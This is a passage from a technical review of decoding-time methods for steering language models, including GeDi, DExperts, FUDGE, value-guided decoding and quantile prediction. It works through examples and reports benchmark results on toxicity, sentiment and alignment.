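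A large exponent can also work against what the user wants. If h is the true probability of the attribute, h³⁰ is the probability that 30 independent completions would all have it. For B in the worked example, 0.8³⁰ is about 0.0012, so B's probability falls from 0.324 to less than 0.001. Almost every text is then A, and the mean score drops from 5.9 to 4.0. As the exponent grows further, the rule comes closer to always choosing the token with the highest attribute probability, however low its probability under the base model. These numbers illustrate the effect of the exponent rather than GeDi's actual behaviour, because GeDi's adjusted posterior is a different quantity from h.

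The filter sorts the candidate tokens by their posterior and keeps the top ones until they account for at least a fraction ρ of the reweighted probability. It also keeps any other token whose posterior exceeds τ, and removes the rest. With the true probabilities from the worked example, it would keep only A, because B's posterior of 0.8 does not exceed τ. The filter can therefore remove texts that have the attribute, which exact conditioning never does.

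Krause and colleagues chose these settings by reading samples and checking them with an automatic classifier. With the same settings, their guide for avoiding toxic text sometimes ended samples mid-sentence. They attributed this to the guide being unable to classify a text confidently as non-toxic until it was complete. Exact conditioning would also make early endings somewhat more likely, since every further token brings some risk of toxicity. If a text has a 95% chance of staying non-toxic when continued, exact conditioning multiplies the odds of stopping by only 1.05, but an exponent of 30 raises this factor to 4.7. Krause and colleagues solved the problem by hand, adding a bias of 2 that raised the assumed prior probability of non-toxic text to 88%, and raising τ to 0.97.

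### GeDi's results in 2020

Krause and colleagues asked people to rate continuations of 50 book passages for positivity, from 1 to 5. Unguided GPT-2 XL scored 3.18. GeDi raised the score to 3.65 when guiding towards positive text and lowered it to 1.98 when guiding towards negative text, compared with 3.53 and 2.62 for PPLM. The guide was trained on film reviews, but raters thought only 2% of GeDi's positive continuations resembled one, compared with 61% when the guide wrote the positive text itself.

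On prompts likely to provoke aggressive text, GeDi reduced average toxicity from 1.45 to 1.17 on a scale from 1 to 3, and ratings of language quality rose slightly. It raised topic relevance on a five-point scale from 1.95 to 4.41 for business and from 1.31 to 3.81 for sport. GeDi took 0.095 seconds per token, compared with 0.060 for the unguided model and 3.116 for PPLM.

These results show strong control with little computation, but they do not test exact conditioning, because Krause and colleagues used tuned settings, always chose the most likely token and penalised repeated words. In the worked example, always choosing the most likely token would give A every time, even with perfect weights.

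### DExperts: using the ratio directly

DExperts also compares a model of wanted text with a model of unwanted text, but skips the class posterior. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DEXPERTS*, fine-tuned an "expert" on one kind of text and an "anti-expert" on the other. They then added the difference between the two models' logits to the base model's logits:

p′(x) ∝ p(x) · [P⁺(x) / P⁻(x)]^α.

P⁺ and P⁻ are the next-token probabilities of the expert and anti-expert. Liu and colleagues set the control strength α to 2.0 for toxicity and 3.2 for sentiment after comparing attribute control with fluency. They truncated the base model's candidates before adding the difference.

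DExperts differs from exact conditioning even with α = 1 and perfect experts. If P⁺ and P⁻ exactly described the base model's texts with and without the attribute, Bayes' rule would make their ratio proportional to the odds h/(1 − h). These odds are close to h when the attribute is rare, so the two rules almost agree, but they differ greatly when the attribute is common, as non-toxicity is. If one token carries a 1% risk of toxicity and another a 2% risk, exact conditioning gives them weights of 0.99 and 0.98. The odds are 99 and 49, so DExperts would favour the safer token by a factor of about 2, or about 4 with α = 2. It therefore penalises small risks much more than is needed to sample non-toxic texts in their original proportions.

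Liu and colleagues compared the methods on GPT-2 large, generating 25 short continuations for each prompt. The toxicity test used non-toxic prompts. In the sentiment test, they steered towards positive text from neutral prompts and from negative prompts that the base model had continued only negatively.

| Method | Prompts with at least one toxic continuation | Perplexity, toxicity test | Positive texts, neutral prompts | Positive texts, negative prompts |
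|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged GPT-2 | 52.0% | 25.5 | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| PPLM | 51.8% | 32.6 | 52.7% | 8.7% |
| GeDi | 21.7% | 60.0 | 86.0% | 26.8% |
| DExperts | 12.8% | 32.4 | 94.5% | 36.4% |

GeDi controlled the text far better than PPLM, but its perplexity was more than twice that of the unchanged model, which suggests that its weights often forced unnatural words. DExperts had stronger control than GeDi and harmed fluency less. Liu and colleagues concluded that combining the models' probabilities directly works better than using them to estimate a class probability. The comparison doesn't isolate that choice, though, because the methods also differed in training data, tuning and truncation. The toxicity and sentiment scores in the table come from automatic classifiers. In a smaller human evaluation comparing DExperts with each of the other three methods, raters judged its text less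 toxic more often than they judged it more toxic.

### FUDGE: predicting the finished text's label

Yang and Klein estimated h more directly with FUDGE ("future discriminators for generation"), which trains a classifier on every prefix of each training text. Each prefix gets the label of the finished text, so every prefix of a formal sentence counts as formal, even the first word alone.

With this procedure, the usual log loss is lowest when the classifier's output for each prefix is the fraction of training texts with that prefix that have the attribute. If the base model wrote the training texts, this fraction estimates h, which is the right target. In the worked example, about 80 of every 100 texts that begin with B score above 0, so the classifier would learn to output about 0.8 after seeing B alone.

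A classifier trained only on finished texts would have no such basis for judging B. It would also undervalue words that make the attribute more likely later without having it themselves. Yang and Klein illustrate this with a passage that had to be about space, in which FUDGE wrote "a mysterious ship that would land on Earth". "Ship" was not on the list of space words, but it made a listed word, "Earth", more likely later.

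In another example, a line of verse had to rhyme with "fear" and end on its tenth syllable. After seven syllables, a test of whether the text so far rhymes would have favored "clear", which rhymes but would have come too early. FUDGE chose "pretty" first, so that "clear" could follow as the tenth syllable.

This may help explain why Dathathri and colleagues' weighted-decoding baseline for sentiment failed. Its classifier was trained on whole reviews, so it estimated a different quantity.

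During generation, FUDGE appends each of the base model's 200 most likely next tokens to the prefix, runs the classifier on the result, and multiplies the classifier's probability by the base model's probability for that token. It needs only the base model's output probabilities, and the classifier can be much smaller than the base model. Yang and Klein point out that a user could strengthen the control by multiplying the classifier's output logits by a constant, but they chose not to because that would depart from Bayes' rule.

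To control several attributes, FUDGE multiplies the outputs of separate classifiers. This is correct if the attributes are independent given the prefix, but it counts the same risk twice if they overlap. In the worked example, "scores above 0" and "does not score −10" each have probability 0.8 after B, and the probability that both hold is also 0.8. Multiplying gives 0.64 instead, which lowers B's share from 0.324 to 0.277.

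### FUDGE's results in 2021

Yang and Klein first tested FUDGE on poetry, with GPT-2 medium as the base model. The model received the first line of the final couplet from each of Shakespeare's 154 sonnets and had to write a second line that had the right metre, rhymed with the first and ended a sentence. They trained a classifier for each requirement on 10 million samples from the base model. These samples contained almost no correct couplets.

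FUDGE satisfied all three requirements in 44% of cases, compared with 21% for a version of the base model fine-tuned for the task and 0% for both PPLM and the unchanged model. Yang and Klein suspect that PPLM failed because its small classifiers could not extract metre and rhyme from the model's last hidden layer. Shakespeare's own lines scored only 45% because the automatic checker rejected archaic pronunciations and loose rhymes.

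With exact probabilities at every step, all the completions would have succeeded, so the shortfall from 100% to 44% came from inexact estimates and the limited set of candidates. The control also made the text less fluent. Average perplexity rose from 44.3 to 70.9, and the estimated probability of being grammatical fell from 0.52 to 0.44.

The second experiment used the topics and setup of the PPLM paper. Yang and Klein counted how many different topic words each passage used from a second list, which they had withheld from the methods. FUDGE averaged 0.59, compared with 0.48 for PPLM without reranking, 0.22 for the unchanged model, and 0.14 for adding a constant to the logits of the words on the first list. In a direct comparison, people judged 74% of FUDGE's passages to be on topic and 45% of PPLM's, with similar fluency. FUDGE took 15 minutes to generate 420 passages, while PPLM took a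 few hours.

Yang and Klein did tune the strength of control in the topic experiment. They trained a classifier to predict whether a given word would appear later in the text. A passage can be on topic without using every word on the list, so they assumed that about four would be enough, a number they chose using a separate topic. They then averaged over all choices of four words, which raises each word's probability to the power 4/N for a list of N words, or 0.04 for a list of 100. The classifier estimates a well-defined probability for each word, but the combined weight is not the probability of any single event.

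The third experiment used FUDGE to make an off-the-shelf model's translations from Spanish more formal. FUDGE raised formality slightly, from 0.45 to 0.51 as rated by a separate classifier, and raised the BLEU score, which measures overlap with reference translations, from 16.98 to 17.96. Translating first and then rewriting the result with a style-transfer model gave a formality of 0.96, but BLEU fell to 7.87 because the rewriting lost much of the meaning. FUDGE's own formality classifier was trained on human-written sentences about entertainment, so its predictions did not reflect how the translation model would continue. FUDGE also chose the most likely token at each step instead of sampling.

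### How later researchers used and changed these methods

FUDGE follows Bayes' rule only when its control strength is 1, and later researchers often dropped this restriction. Shi, Cai and Yang (2024), in *LiFi*, used FUDGE as a baseline and chose its control strength from values between 100 and 1,250. When they steered GPT-2 medium from neutral prompts towards positive text, FUDGE's average probability of positive sentiment was 94.8%, compared with 90.9% for DExperts, and its perplexity was also lower. A user who only wants the attribute to appear as often as possible may prefer such a setting, but the resulting texts no longer keep the base model's proportions.

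In a recent application, *LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait*, Aperstein, Halifa and colleagues (2026) used two BERT classifiers (BERT is a language model often used for classification) to guide a larger model. One predicted whether a headline would be clickbait, and the other predicted which devices it would use to attract readers, such as a question or an emotional appeal. Like Yang and Klein, they trained the classifiers on every prefix of each headline, using the finished headline's label, but they gave short prefixes less weight because these contain little evidence.

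Their formula also departs from Bayes' rule by subtracting λS from each token's log-probability, where S is the predicted probability of clickbait. This multiplies the token's probability by exp(−λS), whereas conditioning on a headline that isn't clickbait would multiply it by 1 − S. With their setting of λ = 1, a token certain to produce clickbait keeps 37% of its probability before renormalization, while exact conditioning would remove it.

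The clickbait classifier separated neutral from clickbait headlines almost perfectly, but the test clickbait came from the same kind of automatic rewriting as its training data. Aperstein and colleagues give only a few examples from the full system. Some guided headlines are more restrained, while others are debatable. With clickbait control on, a report of a defence contract became a headline ending "But at What Cost to Taxpayers?" The examples show that the method can change a headline's style, but not how reliably it avoids clickbait.

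Methods based on class-conditional models also have difficulty with long texts. In *LaPA²*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied Air-Decoding, a later method in the style of GeDi. The second half of the text matched the intended sentiment 91.8% of the time in texts of 256 tokens, but only 74.9% of the time in texts of 512 tokens. The rate for the first half fell only from 94.3% to 92.5%. They attribute the decline to the class code's position at the start of the text, where it receives a smaller share of the model's attention as the text grows. The guide's two predictions then become more alike, which weakens the steering.

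Another approach replaces the learned forecast with a calculation. Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck (2025), in *TRACE Back from the Future*, approximate the base model with a hidden Markov model, which moves between a fixed number of internal states and produces one token from each. Its future depends only on its current state, so a program can add up all possible continuations efficiently, working backwards from the end of the text. For state z at position t, the expected contribution of the remaining tokens is

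Eₜ(z) = Σ P(z′ | z) · [Σ P(x | z′) · w(x)] · Eₜ₊₁(z′),

where the outer sum runs over next states z′ and the inner one over tokens x. The numbers w(x) come from a very simple classifier, which gives each token a value between 0 and 1 and multiplies the values together. If an insult has a value of 0.2 and neutral words have 1, a text with two insults gets a 4% probability of being non-toxic.

This calculation is exact for the hidden Markov model, so the errors come from how that model differs from the base model and from the classifier's simplicity. A product of token values can't represent how "not" reverses the meaning of a later word, and Weng and colleagues acknowledge that real attributes don't fully fit this form. Even so, they report less toxicity than the trained and sampling-based alternatives on GPT-2 large and Gemma 2B, with about 10% more time per token. Adding an attribute requires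 only new token values, without retraining the base model or the hidden Markov model. To imitate the styles of 76 real or fictional characters, they fitted these values in about three seconds per character.

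## Steering by the expected score of the finished text

Many goals are matters of degree, such as the accuracy of a summary or the helpfulness of a reply, but conditioning on an attribute treats all texts that have it alike. Value-guided methods account for these differences by predicting the average score that the finished text will get and raising a token's probability more when the predicted score after that token is higher.

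### The case for forecasting a score

The idea comes from reinforcement learning, the study of how to choose actions that bring high rewards later. Here each token is an action, and the reward comes when the text ends. As with FUDGE, the program can use a forecast to favour tokens based on the text they are likely to lead to.

In *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning*, Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues (2022) argue that ordinary training gives a model knowledge without directing it toward the user's goals. Reinforcement learning can train the model toward a goal, but it usually requires the model to write new text and have it rated, which is impractical for conversations with people. Offline reinforcement learning uses scored text from existing logs instead. It can also outperform the people who wrote the logs by combining good beginnings and good endings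 from different texts.

*Value Augmented Sampling for Language Model Alignment and Personalization* (Han, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2024) makes a more practical case for steering a frozen language model. Reranking many complete texts works well but takes a lot of computation for every answer. Retraining the model with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, reduces the computation per answer, but a forecaster has to learn to predict the scores of a model that keeps changing, which Han and colleagues blame for PPO's instability. Freezing the language model gives the forecaster a fixed target. The user can then adjust the strength of the steering or add another goal without retraining anything, and can steer a model that is only available through an API.

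### Values and Q-values

The value of a prefix, V(prefix), is the expected score of the finished text if the base model completes it. The Q-value of a token, Q(prefix, x), is the expected score after adding that token. Adding a given token to a given prefix always produces the same longer prefix, so

Q(prefix, x) = V(prefix + x).

In the worked example, the Q-values of A, B and C are 4, 6 and 0. Their average under the base probabilities is 3.8, the value of the prompt. A token's advantage is its Q-value minus the value of the prefix, so B's advantage is 2.2.

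If the score is 1 for texts with some attribute and 0 for the rest, the value is the probability that the finished text will have the attribute. FUDGE's classifier therefore estimates the value for this kind of score.

### Two ways to learn a value

One way to estimate a prefix's value, meaning the expected score of the finished text, is to train a network by regression on final scores. This extends FUDGE's labelling of prefixes to graded scores. The network learns to predict each prefix's label with the smallest squared error, and if the base model wrote the training texts, the best prediction is the prefix's value. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024) call this variant CD-FUDGE in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*.

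The labels are noisy. Texts that begin with B score 10 or −10, with a standard deviation of 8, so the average of four such scores has a standard error of 4, twice the difference between the values of A and B.

Bootstrapping reduces this noise by learning from the network's own predictions one token ahead. Mudgal and colleagues call their version CD-Q. Its target for an unfinished prefix is

Σ p(x | prefix) · V(prefix + x),

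and for a finished text it is the score itself. Once the network has learned that B's two endings are worth 10 and −10, the target for B is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−10) = 6, however few texts it has seen. The training texts also need not come from the base model. In exchange, training needs the base model's probabilities at every step, and an error in a late prediction spreads back to earlier ones. Han and colleagues use TD(λ), a standard method that blends targets from one token ahead, several tokens ahead and the final score.

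Better forecasts lead to better steering. Han and colleagues measured their value network's squared error against the average score of ten sampled completions. Tripling the training set from 32,000 to 96,000 examples cut this error from 0.852 to 0.676 and raised the steered text's reward from 0.287 to 0.411.

### The objective at each token

A value does not determine a weight by itself. Mudgal and colleagues derive one from an explicit trade-off. For the next-token distribution q, they maximise

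J(q) = λ · [Σ q(x) · V(prefix + x) − V(prefix)] − KL(q‖p).

The bracket is the gain in expected score if q chooses the next token and the base model writes the rest. The last term is the cost of moving away from the base model, and λ sets how much divergence a point of score is worth. V(prefix) is the same for every q, so the identity for reweighted distributions given earlier applies with log w(x) = λV(prefix + x). The unique best choice is

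p′(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(λ · V(prefix + x)).

With λ = 0.5, the worked example gives the following.

| First token | Base probability | Value | Weight | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 4 | 7.39 | 3.69 | 0.372 |
| B | 0.3 | 6 | 20.09 | 6.03 | 0.607 |
| C | 0.2 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.020 |

The expected score rises from 3.8 to 5.13 at a divergence of 0.27 nats, so J is 0.39. Choosing B every time would raise the expected score to 6, but the divergence of 1.20 nats would lower J to −0.10, which is worse than leaving the model unchanged.

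If the base model writes the rest of the text, steering the first token doubles the share of texts scoring −10, from 6% to 12%. The rule doesn't account for this increase, since it would give B the same weight as a token that always led to a score of 6. If the second token is steered too, the probability of the bad ending after B falls from 20% to about 0.001%, and the mean score rises to 7.6. Later steering can therefore remove a risk that the first weight didn't reflect, as long as some later token still separates the good endings from the bad ones.

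It also makes the forecast for B too low. B is worth almost 10 under continued steering, but the objective values it at 6 because it assumes that steering stops right after each token. Mudgal and colleagues acknowledge that their objective is more restrictive than the usual one for whole texts. Han and colleagues present the same formula as the solution for whole texts, but Cohen and colleagues' derivation showed that the ideal correction for whole texts averages the exponential of the reward, not the reward itself.

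The value of λ is meaningful only relative to the units of the score. Dividing every score by 10 and multiplying λ by 10 leaves the probabilities unchanged, as does adding a constant to every score. No finite λ reduces a weight to zero, so C keeps a 2% chance here. Exact conditioning on a score above 0 would rule C out.

### Six versions of the rule

Several methods from 2022 to 2024 use values in this way, but they differ in what they forecast and which tokens they adjust. Besides those already introduced, they include CriticControl (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2022, *Critic-Guided Decoding for Controlled Text Generation*) and RAD (Deng and Raffel, 2023, *Reward-Augmented Decoding*).

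| Method | What the network learns to predict | Training texts | Weight on token x | Tokens it adjusts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit language Q-learning (ILQL) | Score reachable by good continuations | Logged text | exp(β · (Q − V)) | All |
| CriticControl | Probability of the attribute | Base model's own | V(prefix + x) / V(prefix) | Top 10 |
| CD-FUDGE | Final score | Base model's own | exp(λ · V(prefix + x)) | All |
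| CD-Q | Average prediction one token ahead | Any scored text | exp(λ · V(prefix + x)) | All |
| Value Augmented Sampling (VAS) | Blend of later predictions and final score | Base model's own | exp(β · V(prefix + x)) | Top k |
| RAD | Label of the finished text | Text labelled by people | exp(β · predicted reward) | Top k |

Some of these methods are more alike than they look. ILQL adds β(Q − V) to each logit, but V is the same for every candidate token, so it cancels on renormalisation and each token's weight is exp(βQ). The divisor in CriticControl's ratio would also cancel if the method adjusted every token, leaving the probability of the attribute as the weight. That would be FUDGE's rule, with a critic trained by reinforcement learning in place of a classifier. But CriticControl adjusts only ten tokens, and the divisor keeps their weights on the same scale as those of the other tokens,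 which the method treats as leaving the value unchanged. VAS similarly gives every token outside the top k the average value of the top k, while RAD removes those tokens.

The ratio works for probabilities but not for scores in general. It fails when scores are negative, and even when they are positive, it depends on where the scale begins. In the worked example, it would give B a probability of 0.474 at the first token. Adding 10 to every score, without any change to the texts, would make that 0.348.

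RAD's predictions have the same mismatch with the base model as GeDi's. Deng and Raffel train a small model on comments and reviews that people wrote and labelled, giving longer prefixes more weight. Troshin, Niculae and Fokkens (2024) point out in *On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation* that a model trained this way estimates the expected label under the distribution of the training data.

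Value networks have a clear advantage when a user wants several qualities at once. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, so a program can add the outputs of separately trained value networks with any weights the user chooses. It doesn't have to assume that the qualities are independent, as FUDGE does when it multiplies probabilities. Han and colleagues used this to improve three qualities of summaries together. A model trained with PPO on the sum of the same three rewards shifted between them and ended up favouring one.

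### Forecasting better continuations than the average

A value learned from logged text reflects what usually happened next in that text. Snell and colleagues imagine a set of film reviews in which most that begin "The movie wasn't" are negative, but the most enthusiastic reviews of all also begin that way. "Was" then has the better average, but a writer who wants a positive review and can control the rest of the sentence should choose "wasn't".

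ILQL shifts the value toward better continuations. It learns Q and V together. The target for Q(prefix, x) is V(prefix + x) plus any immediate reward. ILQL fits V to the Q-values of the tokens that follow the prefix in the data, using expectile regression, which weights squared errors by τ where Q is above V and by 1 − τ where Q is below. At τ = 0.5, V is the ordinary average of these Q-values. As τ approaches 1, V approaches the highest of them, and repeated updates pass this value back to earlier prefixes.

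In the version of the worked example where B leads to the bad ending 80% of the time, the average score after B is −6, so the ordinary value rule avoids B. With τ = 0.95, B's value becomes 6.5, which is above A's 4. Choosing B is then better only if the program steers strongly enough toward the good ending. With β = 0.5, the probability of the bad ending after B drops to about 0.02%. With β = 0.1, it is still 35%, so the mean score after B is only 3.0 and A would have been the better choice.

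The network can also overestimate the value of tokens that rarely or never appear in the data, because training has few or no examples to correct the estimate. ILQL adds a training term that lowers the values of such tokens.

Snell and colleagues tested ILQL with GPT-2 small. In one task, the model asked questions about a hidden picture and lost a point for every turn in which another program could not identify the picture from the dialogue. All methods did about equally well because the logged questions already suited this goal. The researchers then took away two points each time the other speaker answered "yes" or "no". ILQL scored −5.57, compared with −5.91 for ordinary values, −7.48 for training on the best dialogues only, and −10.85 for training on all of them.

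Most of that improvement came from using values. The extra step of looking beyond the average added little, though it helped more on Reddit comments. The reward there was 10 for each comment that a separate classifier predicted would receive net upvotes. When trained on real votes, ILQL averaged 9.83 and ordinary values averaged 6.23. When the training labels were a model's predictions of the votes, both reached the maximum of 10, and both also eliminated comments flagged as toxic. The benefit of the extra step therefore depends on the goal and the data. ILQL took about twice as long to train as ordinary fine-tuning.

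### The cost of a forecast for every candidate

A network that estimates V, like FUDGE's classifier, needs a separate evaluation for each candidate token. Deng and Raffel reduce the computation by storing the network's intermediate results for the prefix, so the network processes only the new token. They estimate that RAD, with GPT-2 small as the forecaster and 20 candidates, multiplies the computation for GPT-2 large by 3.4 but adds only 3% for LLaMA 65B, which is about 80 times as large as GPT-2 large.

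A network that estimates Q can give a number for every token in a single pass, as GeDi does. Han and colleagues tried this and found that the large vocabulary made Q harder to learn. Single-pass networks are also limited in what they can represent. Troshin and colleagues arrange the estimates in a table with a row for each prefix and a column for each token. A standard single-pass network can reproduce the table only if the table's rank, the number of linearly independent rows, is no greater than the network's width. Rules that depend on exact combinations, such as which surnames may follow which first names, can require a table of higher rank.

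Controlling toxicity and sentiment does not seem to require high-rank score tables. The tables RAD learned for them had a rank below the network's width of 768, although the vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens. A single-pass version trained to imitate RAD controlled toxicity about as well, with similar fluency, on both GPT-2 large and LLaMA 2.

### Results on GPT-2 and its contemporaries

CriticControl's critic was trained on texts that GPT-2 medium wrote and a separate model rated. In the 2022 topic test, human judges rated 89% of its passages as on topic, compared with 78% for FUDGE and 45% for PPLM. In direct comparisons, they found CriticControl more relevant than FUDGE 53% of the time and less relevant 32% of the time. For sentiment, an automatic classifier rated 90% of CriticControl's film reviews positive, compared with 84% of GeDi's, but human judges preferred each method equally often.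 The classifier was the same kind as the one that supplied the rewards, which may explain why its ratings differed from the human judgments.

Deng and Raffel reused the setup of the DExperts toxicity test. They rescored the older methods' texts because the commercial toxicity classifier had changed since 2021, so the toxicity rates are lower than in the original DExperts results.

| Method | Average toxicity of the worst continuation | Prompts with a toxic continuation | Perplexity |
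|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged GPT-2 large | 0.384 | 25.7% | 11.3 |
| GeDi | 0.242 | 5.5% | 60.0 |
| DExperts | 0.201 | 2.1% | 32.4 |
| RAD, β = 10 | 0.265 | 7.6% | 12.5 |
| RAD, β = 100 | 0.148 | 0.5% | 13.7 |
| RAD, β = 300 | 0.099 | 0.1% | 20.0 |

The values of β are large because the rewards lie between 0 and 1. At β = 100, a difference of 0.05 in predicted reward multiplies the odds of choosing the higher-reward token over the other by about 148.

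RAD reduced toxicity more than DExperts did, but the gap in fluency is less certain. The DExperts paper reported a perplexity of 25.5 for the unchanged model, while Deng and Raffel report 11.3 for the same model but keep the old figures for GeDi and DExperts. The difference probably comes from sampling, since stricter truncation lowers perplexity. The RAD figures in the table come from sampling among the top 20 tokens. With the top 50, perplexity at β = 100 rises from 13.7 to 19.0. CriticControl's comparison on the same prompts has the same weakness.

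On LLaMA 65B, β = 100 lowered the first toxicity measure from 0.337 to 0.232, a smaller reduction than on GPT-2. Deng and Raffel suggest that the forecaster scored some prefixes inaccurately because it splits words into tokens differently from LLaMA. Raising β to 500 lowered toxicity to 0.133 but nearly tripled perplexity.

### When choosing between blocks works better

Mudgal and colleagues ran their experiments on PaLM 2-XXS, a small Google model, and measured the reward gained for a given KL divergence over whole texts. When the goal was longer replies, token-by-token steering with either CD-FUDGE or CD-Q achieved a better trade-off between reward and divergence than PPO, DPO and IPO, the last two of which train on pairs of answers. For helpful and harmless replies, token-by-token steering improved little on these methods.

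The value networks were probably too inaccurate for the harder goal. They identified which of two finished replies people had preferred 63% of the time, compared with 71% for the reward model used to train them and 50% for guessing. Predicting the value of an unfinished reply is even harder, and the error is often larger than the difference in value between two candidate tokens.

The same networks worked better when used to choose between longer pieces of text. In this blockwise version, the base model writes K continuations of, for example, 32 tokens each. The program keeps the one with the highest value and repeats from there. With six candidates per block, blockwise CD-Q matched the length gains of choosing the best of 50 complete replies. It also improved helpfulness and harmlessness substantially, though not as much as choosing between complete replies. Longer blocks gave better trade-offs,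 presumably because more of the outcome is settled by the end of a long block. However, this is a form of reranking, so it gives up direct control of token probabilities, and the size of its effect depends on K and the block length rather than on λ.

Han and colleagues had more success with VAS, which steers generation token by token. In evaluations by GPT-4, with LLaMA 2 7B as the base model, VAS's replies won 55% of comparisons with DPO's and were rated about as highly as the best of 128 samples. VAS also raised GPT-3.5's success rate at using a property-search tool from 62.8% to 84.5%, with access only to the model's five most likely tokens at each step. The reward in the tool task was whether the sequence of tool calls succeeded, which is a much clearer signal than a preference between two replies.

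### Value steering on newer models

Steering produces prefixes that the base model rarely writes, so the value network has to score text unlike its training data. *Evolutionary Guided Decoding* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by training in rounds. The method samples four replies per prompt, trains a value network, steers the model with it, and then trains again on the steered replies. In the worked example with λ = 0.5, B would almost always end well after the first round of steering, so the second round would raise its value from 6 to nearly 10 and its probability from 0.607 to 0.92.

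On dialogue with Llama 3 8B, GPT-4 preferred the steered replies over the base model's replies 77.5% of the time after two rounds. The rates were 68.5% for VAS, 64.9% for regression on final scores and 72.5% for DPO. In a summarisation test, the older value methods began to lose reward once divergence from the base model passed 0.4, while the new method kept improving. This fits the explanation that the older methods' predictions fail on text far from the base model's own.

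Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*, question whether a program should steer every token. They first compared ways of getting the values, applying the exponential rule at every step. A separate reward model scored the replies to 100 harmful requests and 100 ordinary instructions, and higher scores were better.

| Source of the values | Qwen3-1.7B, harmful requests | Qwen3-1.7B, instructions | Llama-3.2-1B, harmful requests | Llama-3.2-1B, instructions |
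|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | −6.47 | 1.81 | −21.17 | −17.96 |
| Reward model applied to unfinished text (ARGS) | −3.51 | −9.57 | −17.34 | −18.05 |
| Regression on final scores | 12.99 | 3.13 | −6.37 | −12.43 |
| Hu and colleagues' loss | 16.25 | 5.53 | −3.78 | −8.52 |

ARGS, an earlier method, scores unfinished replies with a reward model built for finished ones, rather than predicting the finished reply's score. On ordinary instructions, this made both models worse. A learned value function helped in all four cases.

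The best results came from a loss that requires only that the predictions for a reply's prefixes average out to its score. Hu and colleagues object that regression gives every prefix the same label, whatever each token contributed. The true values in the worked example don't meet the new requirement, since those for B and its good ending are 6 and 10, which average 8 instead of 10. Predictions of 0 for B and 20 and −20 for its endings would fit perfectly, but they would rank B below A. The loss therefore lets the network distribute credit freely along the reply. This evidently helps in practice, but the predictions are no longer value estimates in the usual sense, so the theory behind the exponential rule doesn't apply to them.

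Hu and colleagues then steered only where the base model's next-token distribution had high entropy, meaning that the probability was spread across several tokens. Steering between 20% and 80% of tokens usually gave the best results. With 20% to 40% of tokens steered, Qwen3 models without instruction training matched or beat their instruction-trained versions on most benchmarks. Llama 3 base models caught up on safety but not on helpfulness or honesty, a shortfall that Hu and colleagues attribute to the base models' poor fluency. The model that scored the outputs belongs to the same family as the one that supplied the training rewards, but GPT-4o's ratings showed the same trends.

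If the network's forecasts were perfect, steering more tokens should not reduce the expected score. In several of these tests it did, and at full coverage a larger multiplier sometimes made the replies much worse. Errors in the forecasts would explain both results. If two tokens are equally good but the network rates one of them 2 points higher, the exponential rule at a multiplier of 1 multiplies that token's probability relative to the other by 7.4. Steering only where the model is not already confident avoids many of these mistakes, though Hu and colleagues note that a confident choice can also have large consequences.

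Other recent systems use values to select text instead of reweighting tokens. *KARL* (2026) trains a model based on Qwen3-4B to predict an agent's chance of success from any point in its work, then repeatedly compares two candidate next steps and keeps the one with the higher prediction. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (2026) uses values as a safety filter.

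## Reweighting by the predicted distribution of scores

An expected score leaves out the spread of possible outcomes, so value steering treated B in the worked example like a token that always leads to a score of 6. Gagne and Dayan predict the distribution of scores, so a user can ask for texts from a chosen part of it. Their interest came from psychology. They wanted to see how a sentence's emotional direction changes from word to word, and steering was a second use for the same predictor.

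### Predicting ten quantiles at every token

Gagne and Dayan ran GPT-2 large (774 million parameters) on about 2 million sentences, mostly from Reddit. At each token they saved the model's last hidden state, a vector of 1,280 numbers that summarises the prefix. Separate classifiers scored the finished sentences. For valence (how positive or negative a sentence is), the score was the probability of positive sentiment minus the probability of negative sentiment. For determination, admiration, annoyance and anxiety, it was the probability that a human rater would label the sentence with that emotion.

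They then trained a small network for each kind of score. It takes the hidden state as input, has one layer of 100 units, and outputs ten numbers, which are its predictions of the 5%, 15%, 25% and so on up to the 95% quantile of the final score. Each network has about 130,000 parameters. As in FUDGE, every prefix gets the finished sentence's label, but the loss is different. For a quantile level α, a prediction q and a final score y, the quantile loss is

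α · (y − q) if y is above q, and (1 − α) · (q − y) if y is below q.

A slight increase in q lowers the loss at a rate of α for every outcome above q and raises it at a rate of 1 − α for every outcome below. The two effects balance when a fraction α of the outcomes lies below q, which makes q the α-quantile. With α = 0.25 in the worked example, the average loss at the prompt is 3.45 for q = −10, 1.55 for q = 0 and 1.59 for q = 4. Training would therefore settle on 0, the 0.25-quantile. Gagne and Dayan smoothed the loss very close to zero and summed it over the ten levels and all the tokens in a sentence.

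They also tried bootstrapping, in which the target for each token is the quantiles predicted after the next token instead of the final score.

### How accurate the predictions were

To test calibration, Gagne and Dayan took a million new sentences and counted how often the final score fell below each predicted quantile. If the predictions were perfect, 15% of scores would fall below the 15% quantile. The largest error for valence was less than 1 percentage point, and the predictions were well calibrated even at the first token, a dozen or more words before the end of a typical sentence. The largest errors for the four emotions were between 2 and 7 points. Few sentences express any one of these emotions strongly, so the networks had fewer high scores to learn from.

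With bootstrapping, the largest error for valence rose to 9 points. Gagne and Dayan suspect the error rose because information about the ending has to pass back through every token, including some with uninformative hidden states. Bootstrapping helps value networks by reducing the noise in final scores, but 2 million sentences may have been enough to average out much of that noise.

A predictor that ignored the text and always gave the quantiles of the whole dataset would also pass this calibration test, although it would be useless for steering. Results for particular prefixes are better evidence. Gagne and Dayan compared the predicted quantiles with the observed ones for the 1,000 most common prefixes, and the largest gap for each prefix averaged 0.1, where valence runs from −1 to 1. For prefixes ending in "but", which often reverses the sentiment, the calibration error was at most 1.8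 points. Most longer prefixes occur only once, so they have no observed distribution to compare with. Gagne and Dayan also report that the predictions sometimes jumped around after rare or unusual tokens.

The predicted distribution contains information that a value lacks. After "I am so", the predicted range of valence became very wide, because a judgement was coming but could be positive or negative. The expected score at such a point can be close to neutral, as it is for a sentence that is certain to end blandly.

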